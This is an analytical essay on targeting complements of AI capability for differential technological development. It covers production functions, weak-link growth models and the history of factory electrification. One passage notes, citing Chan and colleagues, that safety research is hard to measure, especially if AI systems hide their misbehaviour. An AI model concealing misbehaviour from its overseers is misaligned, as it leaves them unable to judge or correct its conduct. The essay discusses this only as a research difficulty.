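# Targeting complements of AI capability for differential technological development

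## What it means to target a complement

Few technologies are much use on their own. Nobody could build a good telescope until craftsmen had learned to grind optical lenses, and later improvements in lenses made better telescopes. Lens grinding is a *complement* of the telescope. A complement is something that makes a technology more useful or productive when more of it is available, as fuel does for a car. Complements include physical inputs, infrastructure, skills and companion inventions. Whoever controls a complement has some influence over the technology that needs it. One proposal for managing dangerous technologies, including AI, is therefore to slow the complements that the danger depends on and speed up those that the safeguards depend on.

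A *substitute*, by contrast, can replace an input or a technology, as gas can replace coal in heating a house, so a plentiful substitute makes the original less valuable. A *bottleneck* is the complement in shortest supply, which limits the output of the whole at a given time. A haulage firm with forty lorries and ten drivers will not carry more freight by buying lorries, because drivers are its bottleneck. Once it has hired thirty more drivers, something else will become the bottleneck. How far a shortage of one input holds back the whole depends on how easily other inputs can replace it, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

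AI is often described as a *general purpose technology*, meaning one that keeps improving, that many industries use and that leads to further inventions in those industries. The standard example is electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked. A general purpose technology has many complements, which differ between industries, so a shortage of one complement may stop the technology's use in hospitals without affecting its use in banks.

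Policy can act on a technology itself, on its substitutes or on its complements. In the case of nuclear weapons, a treaty can forbid a state from building them, which acts on the technology. An ally can promise to defend that state, which offers a substitute because the promise supplies some of the security that the bomb would. Suppliers can also refuse to sell the state enriched uranium, which is a complement. Targeting a complement is attractive because it may be easier to see than the technology it supports, or controlled by fewer suppliers. But a complement usually has other uses, and a restriction affects those too.

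### Bostrom's proposal and the Sandbrink framework

*Differential technological development* is the broader strategy of influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that risk-reducing ones come before the dangerous ones they guard against. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on threats to humanity's survival and long-term potential. He argued that bans are weak because, in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential. Imperfect regulation may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could be fatal with self-replicating nanobots. Governments and funders can still affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom wanted defences against nanotechnology to be in place before many powers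 could attack with it, and vaccines, drugs and sensors to be developed before biological weapons. He considered developments that help attack and defence equally to be neutral, unless responsible countries made them.

Bostrom mentions only in passing that the pessimism about bans applies to technologies that "do not rely on rare materials or large manufacturing plants". This qualification matters because rare materials and large plants are complements. Where a technology needs them, an enforcer can monitor and withhold them, so the case against restriction is weaker.

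The fullest academic statement came twenty years later in *Differential technology development* (2022), a preprint by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, largely from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their model is climate policy, where governments advanced low-emission technologies to replace polluting ones. The proposal became more modest in revision. The first version proposed a principle of responsible innovation, while the revised abstract offers "one lens" for generating policy options, which decision-makers should then weigh more broadly. *Science and Public Policy* published the final paper in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

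*Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, the team's own summary of its framework, defines four categories of technology. A risk-increasing technology does harm, either insidiously or by making a catastrophe possible. A safety technology modifies the risk-increasing technology to reduce its harm. A defensive technology lowers the risk without changing the risk-increasing technology. A substitute technology gives similar benefits with less risk. With air pollution from cars, the petrol engine is the risk-increasing technology, the catalytic converter is a safety technology, an air purifier in a nearby school is a defensive technology, and the electric car is a substitute.

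"Complement" is missing from the list because it describes a relation between two things rather than a kind of technology. Each of the four technologies has complements. The engine needs petrol, the converter needs unleaded petrol, the purifier needs fresh filters and the electric car needs somewhere to charge. A policymaker who wants cleaner air would restrict the engine's complements and promote those of the other three. The hard cases are complements that serve several categories at once. Roads carry both petrol and electric cars. Synthetic DNA is used in vaccine research and could be used in a weapon, and the same chips can run experiments on making AI more capable or on making it safer. Restricting a shared input slows everything that uses it, and whether this improves safety depends on which uses it slows more.

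### Capability and adoption

Bostrom's 2002 definition referred to retarding the "implementation" of dangerous technologies, while a 2019 restatement referred to their "development". These are different aims that depend on different complements. An AI system's *capability* is what it can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. *Adoption* is the spread of a technology into use.

A society can have a technology without putting it to much practical use, as the case of the wheel in ancient Mexico shows. *Technocalvinism*, Drago's essay against technological determinism, recounts that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but built no carts. Parts of the region did have suitable roads, since the Maya built raised causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of suitable draft animals, which would make this a case of a missing complement. Drago disagrees,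 because people can push wheelbarrows and handcarts, and because the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads rather than pull carts. The llama example is weak evidence about Mexico, since llamas lived in the Andes. The handcart objection is stronger, but a complement can matter without being indispensable. Without animals to pull it, a cart may have been too small an improvement over a porter to be worth building.

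AI capability depends on inputs such as skilled researchers and *research compute*, the computing power that developers spend on experiments to improve their methods. People disagree about which of these is the bottleneck. Drago calls AI an extraordinarily talent-constrained field and cites a billion-dollar offer from Meta that one researcher turned down. But talent may not remain the bottleneck. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI systems that take over parts of AI research. If that happens, software would substitute for scarce researchers, and computing power might become the limit instead. Adoption depends on other things, such as reorganised work, trained staff and ways of checking the output. Chan and colleagues note that scores on AI benchmarks have risen fast, but it remains unclear how directly they translate into productivity when a system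 has to fit into real work.

A policy aimed at the wrong set of complements can therefore fail. Rules that make it hard for hospitals to use AI will not stop a laboratory from training a stronger model, except to the extent that lost sales leave it less money for training. They may also create an *overhang*, unused potential that builds up while one complement is restricted and that users can quickly put to use when the restriction ends. Targeting adoption can still help when it is too late to prevent an invention, because a machine that everyone knows how to build may still need fuel and spare parts. The first version of the Sandbrink preprint argued that differential technological development can still help late in the diffusion of a harmful technology.

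### Foreseeing effects and influencing timing

Sandbrink and colleagues set two requirements for the strategy. Someone must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and someone must be able to change its timing relative to other technologies. They claim only that these are "sometimes viable", and critics have disputed both.

The doubts about foresight are more awkward because they begin with Bostrom's own examples. The 2002 paper recommended getting superintelligence early because it would help against nanotechnology and other dangers, and it listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue vigorously. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now classify work on superintelligence as reducing risk, and expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Nielsen adds five technologies that well-informed people could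 classify either way. A missile shield protects cities, but it might also tempt its owner to strike first. A nuclear force that can retaliate after an attack threatens devastation in order to deter one. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI or give companies a hold over them. Geoengineering might cool the planet or disrupt the Indian monsoon. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side. Nielsen accepts that existing technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials, are often easy to classify, and asks for regular, independent reassessment of the rest.

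The overall effect of speed is just as hard to predict. In the model of *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), large organisations defend with the newest knowledge and small ones attack with knowledge that is *T* years old. If science advances at a rate *g* per year, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability is

(*s*/*o*) × (1 + *g*)^*T*

where *s* and *o* stand for how readily science yields defensive and offensive technology. The ratio rises with *g*, so faster science favours the defenders even when most discoveries lend themselves to attack. With a lag of twenty years, for instance, cutting growth from 2 to 1 percent a year lowers the ratio by about 18 percent. The paper also considers AI that hands small groups a fraction of the knowledge they would otherwise lack. If that fraction were a half, the same cut in growth would cost the defenders only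 about 8 percent, but it would still cost them. All of this rests on attackers being small and late. That fits terrorists better than it fits rival states, or a developer whose own system is the hazard.

Slower can also be safer. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models the scaling-up of a single technology, which can go from harmful to benign as people build institutions and find technical fixes. This happens no faster, and perhaps more slowly, when the technology is in wide use, so keeping the scale down allows more time for it. In the first model, a slowdown in science also delays defences, whereas in this one work on safeguards continues while deployment waits. Restricting an input that all of science shares would resemble the first case, and restricting one that only the hazardous use needs would resemble the second. It is an open question which case applies to AI. Chan and colleagues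 suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research because its progress is harder to measure, especially if systems hide their misbehaviour.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the strongest objection to the second requirement in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They argue that technologies arrive in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, because each appears soon after its prerequisites do. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Mechanize estimates that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained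 GPT-4 two years later.

Drago replies that subsidies kept renewable energy alive until it could compete with fossil fuels, so public choices did change the timing. But most of what the strategy needs already follows from the essay's own premises. Barnett and colleagues grant that restrictions can delay a technology, and delay is enough if a safeguard arrives in the meantime. And if inventions follow promptly once their prerequisites exist, then their timing depends on when the prerequisites arrive. The telescope, one of their examples, came after lens grinding. This makes complements look like a better target than the invention itself, provided that anyone can hold them back. Simultaneous discovery gives some reason to doubt that this is possible for ideas, and less reason to doubt it for factories.

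Sandbrink and colleagues, quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, warn that delay is difficult when progress does not depend on one or a few coordinating actors. But many competitors may share one supplier. Nielsen's example is ASML, the Dutch firm with a near-monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, which the United States pressed to restrict its sales to China. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom gave up on imperfect bans too quickly, and points to opponents of nuclear power, who held back some reactor designs by making them too expensive to develop rather than by outlawing them. Raising the price of a complement also holds back a technology without a ban.

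Foresight and control also tend to come at different times. In 1980 David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can still change a technology while it is young, but they do not yet know what it will do. By the time they know, too much depends on it for them to change it easily. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, recommends examining the conditions for knowledge and for control separately. Complements are one reason to do so, since a few refineries may remain easy to regulate long after millions of people have bought cars.

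### What historical cases can show

The largest collection of evidence on whether anyone has managed this in practice is *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022), a survey by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas. It describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built despite apparent advantages. States gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The Soviet Union cancelled an early version of the internet. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they mistakenly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas counted about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed much more analysis.

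The word "candidate" matters because the causes are disputed. Electric cars held as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s and then lost it. Maas attributes the decline to culture, since buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Critics think it more likely that batteries stored too little energy until lithium-ion cells arrived. Others reply that the two causes are hard to separate, because an electric car's short range and lack of a hand crank were part of what made it seem feminine. The battery explanation is more plausible. On that account, electric cars declined because they lacked a complement, and nobody exercised restraint.

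Nuclear power raises the same problem. The research group AI Impacts includes it in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list of technologies that people did not pursue despite strong incentives. It is one of three investigated cases on the list, and the rest are only "plausible". AI Impacts attributes the outcome to political decisions, growing local opposition and accidents that served as warnings. Barnett and colleagues think forgoing nuclear power required little sacrifice, since countries without reactors could burn coal or gas. They regard nuclear weapons, which have no close substitute, as the proper test.

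Maas sees a bias in the opposite direction. People remember failed arms control but pay little attention to weapons that were never built, and historians may later decide that those weapons could never have worked. Both errors are possible, and a longer list would not correct either. Even a sound list would not settle the matter for AI. Maas points out that past restraint was easier where a project had no profitable uses along the way, or where a single institution owned it, and AI fits neither description well.

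The following sections cover only historical cases in which someone restricted a complement or supplied more of it, and someone recorded the result. Because the intervention and its date are known, we can examine whether supply changed, what users turned to instead, and what else was happening to prices at the time. These cases cannot give a success rate, because they exclude attempts that left no record.

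## When holding back one input holds back the whole

Economists describe how inputs combine with a *production function*, a formula that gives the output a firm or a country can get from any quantities of its inputs. The version they use most for studying bottlenecks keeps the elasticity of substitution constant. For two inputs it is

*Y* = *A* × [*a* × *X*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *Z*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

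Here *Y* is output, and *X* and *Z* are the quantities of the two inputs. *A* is overall productivity, so doubling *A* doubles the output from the same inputs. The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much *X* counts relative to *Z*. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is the percentage by which firms raise their ratio of *Z* to *X* when *X* becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to *Z*. The exponent *ρ* restates *σ* to keep the formula short. When *σ* is 1, *ρ* is zero and the formula breaks down, so economists use the value it approaches as *σ* nears 1, which is *A* × *X*^*a* × *Z*^(1 − *a*).

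Suppose *A* is 1, the two inputs have equal weight, and a firm has 100 units of each. Its output is 100 whatever the elasticity. Someone then cuts *X* to 10, and the firm responds by buying ten times as much *Z*.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output at the start | After *X* falls to 10 | After *Z* rises to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100 | 13 | 13 |
| 1 | 100 | 32 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 43 | about 300 |

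At an elasticity of 0.25, the firm loses seven eighths of its output, and no quantity of *Z* would raise output above 12.6. At an elasticity of 2, output rises to three times its original level. The haulage firm with forty lorries and ten drivers is a more extreme case than the first row, because a lorry cannot replace a driver at all.

A small shortage is not enough to tell which row applies. At the start, a 1 percent cut in *X* reduces output by half a percent in all three rows. Once *X* is down to 10, a further 1 percent cut reduces output by about 1 percent in the first row, half a percent in the second and a quarter of a percent in the third. So where inputs are complements, the elasticity of output with respect to an input rises towards 1 as that input gets scarcer. In competitive markets this elasticity equals the input's share of total costs, so that share is a rough measure of the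 elasticity at current quantities, but not of what it would be after a severe cut.

### Weak links

The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal, an O-ring, too brittle to hold. Michael Kremer named an economic model after the part in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). In his model, making a product takes many tasks, and a failure in one spoils the work done on the others. If ten workers each get their task right 99 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the products have no defects. If one of those workers is replaced by someone who succeeds half the time, the figure drops to 46 percent, even though the other nine are as good as before. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares this to a car in which some parts could withstand 300 miles an hour and others could not.

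Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, extended the idea from tasks to whole industries in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2011). Industries buy from one another, so a poor electricity supply lowers the output of factories, which in turn lowers the output of everyone who buys from them. With an elasticity of substitution below 1 between inputs, Jones could explain very large income gaps between countries without assuming that poor countries do everything badly.

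Jones has since applied weak links to AI with Christopher Tonetti, also at Stanford. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if software became unlimited and free. If an input takes a share *s* of costs, making it unlimited multiplies output by

(1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited software would raise total output by less than 1 percent. Unlimited cognitive work of every kind, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by less than a fifth. According to Conversable Economist, the published version of Jones's essay on the subject has AI replacing half of all inputs and still estimates a gain of only 19 percent.

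Jones and Tonetti do not calculate the effect of reducing an input, but their production function can be used to do so. If software fell to a tenth of its present quantity and everything else stayed the same, output would fall by about half. Restricting an input can therefore reduce output greatly even when adding more of it would raise output only a little. The calculation assumes firms have no time to find replacements, so it describes the immediate loss and overstates later losses.

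### How much growth has depended on new uses for machines

Jones and Tonetti's study is mainly meant to measure how much automation contributed to American growth. In their model, output requires a fixed set of tasks. Within a task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and a firm hands the task to machines once they can do it more cheaply. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3, so every task is a weak link that can limit total output.

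They support that number in two ways. First, estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are nearly always below 1, and one review of the literature puts the average at 0.3. In their model, the elasticity between tasks must be lower than the one between capital and labour. Second, the share of business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing power readily replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on it as it got cheaper.

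Official statistics do not record which tasks machines do. Jones and Tonetti therefore used OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches sources and writes reports, to list the essential tasks of each sector and estimate how far machines had taken them over in each decade. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti combine the estimates with official data on output and incomes, and assume that firms first automate the tasks where labour is expensive. They infer that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

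They then rerun history with machines improving as fast as they really did, but with firms never using them for tasks that machines were not already doing in 1950. This removes 87 percent of productivity growth (the growth in output that additional capital and labour do not explain) between 1950 and 2023. In farming, the same freeze removes only 28 percent. In sectors where the freeze starts in 1987, the losses range from 20 percent in computer manufacturing to 57 percent in motor vehicles.

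This is a freeze on adoption, not capability. The machines of the imaginary 2023 are as good as the real ones, but society gets little from them because the tasks still left to people limit total output. The freeze would also create an enormous overhang.

I would be wary of the exact figure, a reader might say, and with reason.

The loss falls to 57 percent if the elasticity is 0.1, and at 0.5 it passes 100 percent, so productivity would have declined. If machines took over tasks at only half the rate the AI tool estimated, their advantage over people shrinks to at least 0.1 points a year, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth. The exercise also assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly with no new tasks to sell them for. The draft is preliminary, and Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave a few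 weeks earlier, put automation's share of past growth at "around half". The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, though it depends a good deal on the low elasticity they assume.

### Two futures and a dispute about robots

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop. New ideas improve machines, which take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. They run this model twice.

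In the first run, AI continues the historical pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would have been on the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer sector have. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. A model that produces infinite incomes has stopped describing anything real, but the result does show how sharply growth rises when the last weak links are removed. Jones (2026) had already raised the 2040 figure to 13 percent in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides for a talk that May. The second run also starts from growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual trend, so its dates are unreliable.

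Critics think even the fast run is too slow. The blog Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because general-purpose robots should match typical human workers by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from data that end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems that learn across many tasks could have affected the data much. They list jobs that may take decades to automate, such as rewiring a renovated building or calming a dementia patient at night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth requires, and expects the remaining weak links to be things like energy.

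Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the more technical objection that a new idea in the model improves machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. Coey would also separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so that AI could improve itself, and add a stock of digital workers that grows with investment. Two theoretical models support part of this. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that learn from data. When tasks are complements, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps advancing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough.

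For work done on a computer the critics seem to me right.

Jones said in an interview for Stanford's business school (McDowell 2026) that he expected AI to match the best software engineers at everything they do on a computer within five years, if it did not already. By contrast, the 2030 forecast for robots doing physical work has little support so far except progress in other fields.

Both sides accept that weak links limit output, but they disagree about which links are weak and for how long. This suggests that human skills are a poor choice of complement to restrict, since they are the inputs AI is most likely to replace. Energy, factories and chips should remain constraints for longer.

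### Slow benefits and quick harms

A second implication of weak links, described by Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, is that they hold back AI's benefits more than its dangers. If seventeen links in a chain of twenty become infinitely strong, the chain can still carry no more than the weakest of the other three, so the benefits of AI don't arrive until nearly every link is automated. But someone who wants to destroy the chain needs to break only one link. An AI system that is superhuman at software and little else would add little to total output, but a criminal could use it to attack a financial system or a virology laboratory.

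Jones told McDowell that the simulations were reassuring at first because they seemed to leave twenty or thirty years to adapt. Jones is now probably more worried than a year earlier, after considering that the harms could arrive before the benefits. Danielsson (2026) reaches the same view of cyber attacks in *Artificial Intelligence*, lecture slides on the financial system, noting that a defender has to cover everything while an attacker needs only one weak point. The blog Future Economist gives this asymmetry as another reason to spend money on safety now.

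The argument holds only to the extent that the system under attack is a chain, with every link necessary. Banks keep backup records and hospitals keep generators, which can substitute for a broken link. Attackers also depend on chains. The engineered virus in Jones's example requires a design, probably a laboratory, and several rounds of testing, and a failure at any stage may end the project. AI could supply the design without making the other steps easier. This favors targeting complements, because restricting one input that only the attack needs may stop the whole attack.

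Broadly restricting the complements that general use of AI depends on could delay most of the benefits and few of the harms. If a tax doubled the price of running AI models, hospitals and small firms, which need many cheap queries every day, would cut back or give up. So would some of the people who use AI to find and fix security weaknesses. A criminal who needs only one successful break-in, and expects to make a fortune from it, would pay the tax.

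The conclusion changes for complements of capability, because nobody can misuse a model that nobody has trained. Here the slow arrival of benefits favours restriction. If hospitals are waiting for trained staff and reorganised work, they lose little during a one-year delay in getting a stronger model. This argument is more persuasive in Jones and Tonetti's first future than in the second, where each year of delay soon means giving up several percent of income. It also leaves out benefits that depend on few other inputs. According to Conversable Economist, gains in health may matter more than gains in output, and some of those health gains might come quickly from better research tools.

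### When slowing an input favours safety

To see when restricting an input that capability and safety research share helps safety, let *C* be the rate of progress in capability and *S* the rate of progress in safety, and let *e*_C and *e*_S be their elasticities to the shared input *x*. If *x* changes by a small percentage *p*, then *C* changes by *e*_C × *p* percent and *S* by *e*_S × *p* percent. The ratio of safety to capability therefore changes by

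(*e*_S − *e*_C) × *p* percent

Cutting an input makes *p* negative, so the ratio of safety to capability rises only if capability is more sensitive to that input than safety is (*e*_C > *e*_S).

With elasticities of 0.8 for capability and 0.5 for safety, a 10 percent cut in *x* slows capability by about 8 percent and safety by about 5 percent, so the ratio of safety progress to capability progress rises by about 3 percent. If the elasticities were reversed, the same cut would lower the ratio by about 3 percent, and a government that cared about the ratio should subsidise *x* instead.

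An improvement in the ratio may still be too small to help. Suppose a dangerous capability is ten years away at current speed and the safeguard against it is twelve years away. In the favourable case, cutting the input by 10 percent shortens the gap from 24 months to about 21. Closing the gap would require a cut of about 45 percent, and the capability and the safeguard would then both arrive after about sixteen years.

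Even that assumes the elasticities stay at 0.8 and 0.5 however deep the cut, which is true in the production function only when the elasticity of substitution is 1. If it is 0.25 for both kinds of research, *x* becomes the bottleneck for both as it gets scarcer, and both elasticities rise towards 1. Halving the input then improves the ratio by 14 percent. Cutting it by 90 percent stops most research of both kinds but improves the ratio by only 17 percent, which is the most any cut can achieve. The safeguard in the example needs a 20 percent improvement to be ready on time, so no cut would be enough.

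The outcome is very different if safety researchers can manage without the input and capability researchers cannot. If the starting elasticities stay at 0.8 and 0.5 but safety has an elasticity of substitution of 2, perhaps because its researchers can turn to theory or small experiments, cutting the input by nine tenths leaves safety at 43 percent of its former speed and capability at 11 percent. In this example, the ability to find replacements matters more than the sensitivity anyone could measure before the cut.

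Some safeguards do not use the input at all. Passing laws, deciding court cases, negotiating treaties and training inspectors take as long when chips are scarce as when they are plentiful. Their elasticity to *x* is therefore zero, and any delay to capability gives them more time. In the unfavourable case above, the 10 percent cut delays the capability by about half a year and the technical safeguard by a full year. This gives legislators about six more months but puts the technical safeguard further behind the capability. Whether that is a good trade depends on which safeguard is the bottleneck, and a law that requires safety tests is of little use until somebody has devised tests that work. The extra time also helps only if legislators use it, and they may not act until the danger is close.

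The elasticities will probably shift as AI takes over research. In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) defines the "safety tax" as the investment developers must make to keep their systems safe. The tax rises if AI automates capability research sooner than safety research, and falls if it automates safety research sooner. Cotton-Barratt expects capability research to be automated first, partly because safety is hard to measure, as Chan and colleagues argued, and partly because judging what is safe may take philosophical competence. The gap should close once systems are far more intelligent than people, so the danger is greatest when systems are mildly or moderately beyond human ability. On that view, AI labour is an input that meets the condition for a limited time, and restricting it would do the most good early.

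Governments could also restrict a shared input without making safety researchers pay for it. Jones asks in lecture slides whether to tax GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and use the revenue to subsidise safety. Safety and capability research would both face the higher price, but only safety research would receive the subsidy, so the policy could favour safety even where the two elasticities are equal. Jones thinks spending about 100 billion dollars a year on safety, a third of one percent of American output, is easy to justify. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as safety research, since every laboratory would have a reason to relabel its work.

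### When a temporary push is enough

The restriction can change what researchers choose to work on as well as the speed of research. Economists call this *directed technical change*, and its effects may outlast the restriction. The best-known application, *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012) by Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hemous, models an economy that can use a dirty input or a clean one, where researchers improve whichever pays better.

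The researchers earn more by improving the input with the larger market and more advanced technology, which favours whichever input is ahead. They also earn more by improving an input whose price is high because it is scarce, which favours the one behind. When clean and dirty inputs are good substitutes, the first incentive is stronger, so dirty technology attracts research because it is ahead, and that research keeps it ahead. But a government can tax the dirty input and subsidise clean research until clean technology overtakes. It can then stop, because researchers will find it profitable to keep working on clean technology. Delay makes this harder, since dirty technology's lead grows in the meantime.

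When clean and dirty inputs are only weak substitutes, a temporary policy fails and the government has to keep intervening. When they are complements, growth in clean production raises demand for dirty inputs, and the economy can avoid disaster only by giving up long-run growth. The model also includes something close to a restricted complement. If dirty production depends on an exhaustible resource such as oil, its rising price helps push research towards clean technology without any policy.

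The lesson for AI depends on whether two technologies are substitutes or complements. Two chatbots that do the same job, one safer than the other, are good substitutes, so temporary subsidies or regulation might give the safer design a lasting lead. A safety technique that makes a model fit for sale is a complement to that model, so promoting either one increases demand for the other.

Under the same theory, the inputs that give a restriction the most power at first are also the ones people will work hardest to replace. If an essential input becomes scarce, its price rises, and inventors have a reason to find a way around it, which is Coey's point about directed innovation.

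For any complement that someone proposes to slow, there are then four questions to ask:

1. How essential is it? The share of costs gives the effect of a small cut, but the effect of a large one depends on the elasticity of substitution, and for computing power and AI researchers the published estimates conflict.
2. How soon can users replace it? They may find another input, another supplier or a design that needs less, and the methamphetamine trade shows how a choked supply can recover.
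3. How concentrated is its supply? A few large producers are easier to watch than thousands of small ones, and a single government may have power over all of them.
4. Does safety need it less than capability does? The comparison has to hold at the depth of the proposed cut, and it should include the safeguards that need only time.

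## Electric power in factories and farms, and what AI adoption waits for

Electric motors were available to factories long before the complements that made them worth buying. Farms lacked those complements for even longer. In the 1930s the American government set out to supply them, and economists have since measured the results.

### Inventors and users who wait for each other

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the standard theory of general purpose technologies in 1995. They described such a technology as creating opportunities for other people's inventions rather than providing a finished solution. Their example, quoted in David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003), is the electric motor, which saved some energy but did more good by letting manufacturers design better factories. Improving the general technology raises the return on research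 in the industries that use it, and every good new use makes it more profitable to improve the general technology.

This can leave both sides waiting. Imagine a motor maker who could spend $10,000 on a better motor, and a loom maker who could spend $10,000 on a loom to suit it. If both invest, each earns $15,000, a profit of $5,000. If only one invests, that firm earns $4,000 and loses $6,000, because the new loom is of little use with the old motor. Neither wants to go first, even though both would profit if they both invested. A grant of just over $6,000 to the loom maker would start both projects, because the loom maker would then profit even by investing alone, and the motor maker, knowing this, would invest too. A tax of just over $5,000 on the loom maker's project would stop both.

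Even when both sides invest, they tend to invest too little, because each keeps only part of the gain it creates. Printers who buy motors help pay for improvements that textile mills will later benefit from, but printers don't take that benefit into account.

Helpman and Trajtenberg, in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, turned the idea into a model of growth. Each new general purpose technology draws investment into complementary inputs, and output grows slowly or even falls while people build them. Growth picks up only once there are enough of these inputs. However, the concept of a general purpose technology is easy to apply too broadly. David and Wright complain that other economists' lists range from the waterwheel to the laser, and they doubt that history has been long enough to include so many technological revolutions.

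### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In a typical factory of 1880, one steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned from morning to night even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop an entire room. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces how electricity replaced this system, using the papers and trade journals of the engineers involved.

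Electricity probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. The mill could draw power from a dam some distance upriver, but the weavers worked much as before.

In the 1890s some manufacturers began to divide their machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. General Electric was probably the first to do this on a large scale, with 43 motors at its works in Schenectady, New York. One department could work late without running the machines in the others. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent, but the saving mattered little because fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs.

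The large gains came from putting a motor on every machine, which engineers called unit drive. It often required five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. But the machines no longer had to stand along the drive shafts, so manufacturers could arrange them in the order of the work and run cranes overhead where the belts had been. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, concluded from manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent or more with the same floor space, machines and workers. The reports came from satisfied customers, so the true average was probably lower. Still, they explain why the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they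 had used several times as much power.

According to Devine, electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909, 53 percent in 1919 and 78 percent in 1929. These figures include motors that turned old line shafts as well as motors built into individual machines, such as lathes. The second arrangement, called unit drive, became usual only after the First World War, so for most of the period the share of electric power overstates how much factories had changed.

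### Why the factories waited

Several complements arrived late. Machine tools came with pulleys for belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 percent of their models to run on individual motors. Cheap power from utilities also came late. In 1909 manufacturers generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves, whereas in 1919 they bought it for 57 percent. Some utilities realized that they had to offer more than power to sell it. In 1905 Detroit Edison offered to lend motors to manufacturers, with free engineering and installation, an early case of a supplier paying for its customers' complements.

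The economic historian Paul David put more weight on the old factories. In a 1990 article quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), he argued that it did not pay to replace plants that still worked, even though they suited steam and water power. Working out the details of the new layouts for many kinds of factory in many places also took a body of experienced factory architects and electrical engineers, which did not exist at first.

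Goldfarb (2005), in *Diffusion of general-purpose technologies*, disagrees with David. Goldfarb identified when the first workable electric solutions to particular problems appeared in urban transit, printing and paper making, and compared adoption before and after. Harder technical problems delayed adoption for longer, but once someone had solved them, electrification usually went quickly. A government that wants faster adoption should help firms scrap old equipment and train people if David is right, but pay engineers to solve the hardest applications if Goldfarb is right, because firms would then adopt the technology. The explanations may hold for different industries, since a tram company and a weaving mill had very different amounts of old machinery to scrap.

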